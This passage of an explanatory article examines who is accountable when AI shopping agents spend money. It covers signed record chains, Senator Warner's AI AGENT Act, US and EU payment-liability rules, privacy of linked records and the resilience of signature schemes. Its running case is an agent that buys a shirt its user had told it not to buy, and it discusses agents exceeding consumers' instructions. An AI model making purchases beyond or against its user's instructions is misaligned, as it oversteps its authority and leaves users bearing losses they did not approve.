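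The proposal is an Internet-Draft by a single author, Sharif of CyberSecAI. It isn't an IETF standard, but Sharif intends it to become one and labels it "Standards Track". The March version expired on 2 October 2026. The draft describes no working implementation, and Sharif writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

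A law could require companies to keep better records. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill would require large online platforms to admit agents that users have authorised. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), companies that offer such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agents would have to follow the user's instructions and keep real-time, auditable records.

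The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require an agent to record the actions it takes for a user and show the user those records on request, except any the user has told it to delete. The agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. If a violation affected many users, the FTC would have to count each affected user separately when setting a fine. The introduced bill may differ from this draft.

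The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days to identify open protocols, or to publish model standards where none exist. These would cover:

- permissions that are limited in scope and that the user can withdraw
- checks of an agent's identity and registration
- immediate communication of a withdrawn permission
- auditable records of what agents do.

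In the shirt case, the user could demand the agent's records and might find the purchase call in them. But Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require a verifiable chain across different companies' systems. The draft requires the agent to record actions but doesn't require the shop or the payment service to do the same. It also applies only to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, which would exclude most shops that sell shirts.

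Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't say when an agent's action legally binds the user, or who bears the loss when a properly identified agent acts without authority. Tech Policy Press argued that the privacy and security measures the June draft relied on were not yet in place.

The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it, and that the committee had not voted on it by early December. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

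### Who pays for the shirt in the United States

Until Congress acts, disputes fall under rules written for people who use their own cards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that US law limits what a customer can lose to unauthorised transactions, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if the customer notifies the bank. Card networks often promise to cover that loss too. The bank that issued the card usually refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, unless the shop can show that the customer properly authorised the payment.

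The question is whether the forbidden purchase counts as unauthorised. The user told the agent not to buy, but also gave it access to the account. The federal rules treat the two kinds of card differently:

| | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Whether the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority | Whether the customer gave that person access to the account |
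| Someone with access exceeds the customer's instructions | Depends on the authority they had or seemed to have | Customer is liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions |
| Customer refuses the goods | Can dispute the charge as a billing error | No equivalent federal right |

The debit rules also cover most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. On this reading, a user who had given the agent a debit card could have to pay for a shirt they had told it not to buy. But the rules refer to a "person" with access, and it is unclear whether that includes an AI agent or the company behind it. The ordinary law of agency makes people responsible for what their representatives do within their authority, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts haven't yet applied it to autonomous AI systems.

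PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own, discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, since it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Some large banks have been telling customers that customers may have to pay.

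*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that existing dispute rules don't make clear who bears the loss when a purchase was properly authorised and delivered but the agent used poor judgement. It could be the user, the AI provider, the shop, the platform that ranked the products or the payment company. Wagman suggests settling this in advance, for example by assigning the loss to the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chip cards, making whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear certain fraud losses.

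Under that principle, the agent's company would usually be responsible for Luitel's shirt, because it had the instruction and could have blocked the purchase call. The principle is harder to apply if a shop's false claim about stock persuaded the agent to choose a more expensive shirt, because the shop could have prevented the harm by telling the truth. Applying any such rule therefore requires evidence of where the failure began, which linked records could supply.

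Companies have some reason to delay deciding who is liable. Wagman thinks that private standards are weak on liability because their writers would all prefer someone else to pay. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids part of the problem by asking the user to approve every purchase. Its terms leave delivery and returns to the shop and preserve existing card protections. Warner has asked the Treasury Department for rules on AI agents in finance, according to Biometric Update.

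### The position in the European Union

The shirt buyer has an easier remedy under European law, because the Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. If the user disputes the payment instead, it counts as authorised under the second Payment Services Directive only if the payer consented to it. The bank must prove that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded, and a record that the card was used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer's share of losses from a stolen or misused card is usually at most €50. The directive dates from 2015 and doesn't specify whether giving an AI agent access amounts to consent to everything it buys. The EU's new Product Liability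 Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is unlikely to help, because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an unwanted $29 charge. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

### The privacy cost of linked records

A chain that connects a user's words to every search, order and payment would also be a detailed record of that person's life. Li and Xia acknowledge that a large store of such evidence could become a surveillance system and that a single operator could gain control of identities, rules and behavioural records.

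Their answer is to give each party only the part that it needs. The shop needs to know that the agent may not buy, but not why the user wants a shirt. An envelope can therefore hold several views of the same records, each for a named recipient and purpose, with a list of what it leaves out. Li and Xia propose to measure excess disclosure as

excess = unnecessary fields disclosed / all fields disclosed.

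If the shop needed four fields and received ten, the excess would be six of the ten fields, or 60%. Wagman likewise wants shops and payment services to be able to verify the relevant limits without unnecessarily exposing the user's private instructions.

This reduces what each company learns, but if the same identifier appears in every envelope, companies can still compare records and reconstruct a person's habits. Luitel wants stable identifiers so that investigators can match records, which seems to conflict with protecting privacy. A new identifier for each task would meet much of both needs, because it could link the records of one shirt order without linking that order to the next. The agent's company would still know which tasks belonged to which user, and the shop would usually have a name and an address anyway.

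Deletion is harder to reconcile with a reliable record. A user who has the agent's records deleted, as Warner's draft allows, could lose the instruction "do not buy", the best evidence against the charge. One compromise would be to keep the limits and the order record until the dispute period ends, and delete the rest of the conversation immediately.

### If a signature scheme fails

Every proposal in this section depends on digital signatures. Anyone who found a practical way to forge them could fake a user's consent or a shop's receipt. Older records would become doubtful too, because a forger could backdate a new one. Sharif's chain uses a common signature scheme called ECDSA P-256, which a quantum computer could break, according to the draft.

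The concern became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

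The statement names no algorithm and leaves out the methods, so it doesn't establish that P-256, or any other scheme used for agent purchases, is among those affected.

The natural response is to design records so that companies can replace the signature scheme. Sharif plans to add ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, in a later version. The smallest ML-DSA signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The signatures on the nine records in the shirt's envelope would grow from 576 bytes to about 22 kilobytes in total, which is still trivial for a $29 order.

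New schemes can have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme also built to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, and HAWK isn't one of the NIST standards that the December statement describes as unaffected.

Replacing a signature scheme protects new records but not those that companies have already signed. A company could register its old records in a transparency log that uses a stronger scheme. The log would show that each record existed by the date it was registered, so a forger couldn't later pass off a new record as equally old. This works only if the log remains secure and the company registers its records before anyone can forge the old signatures.
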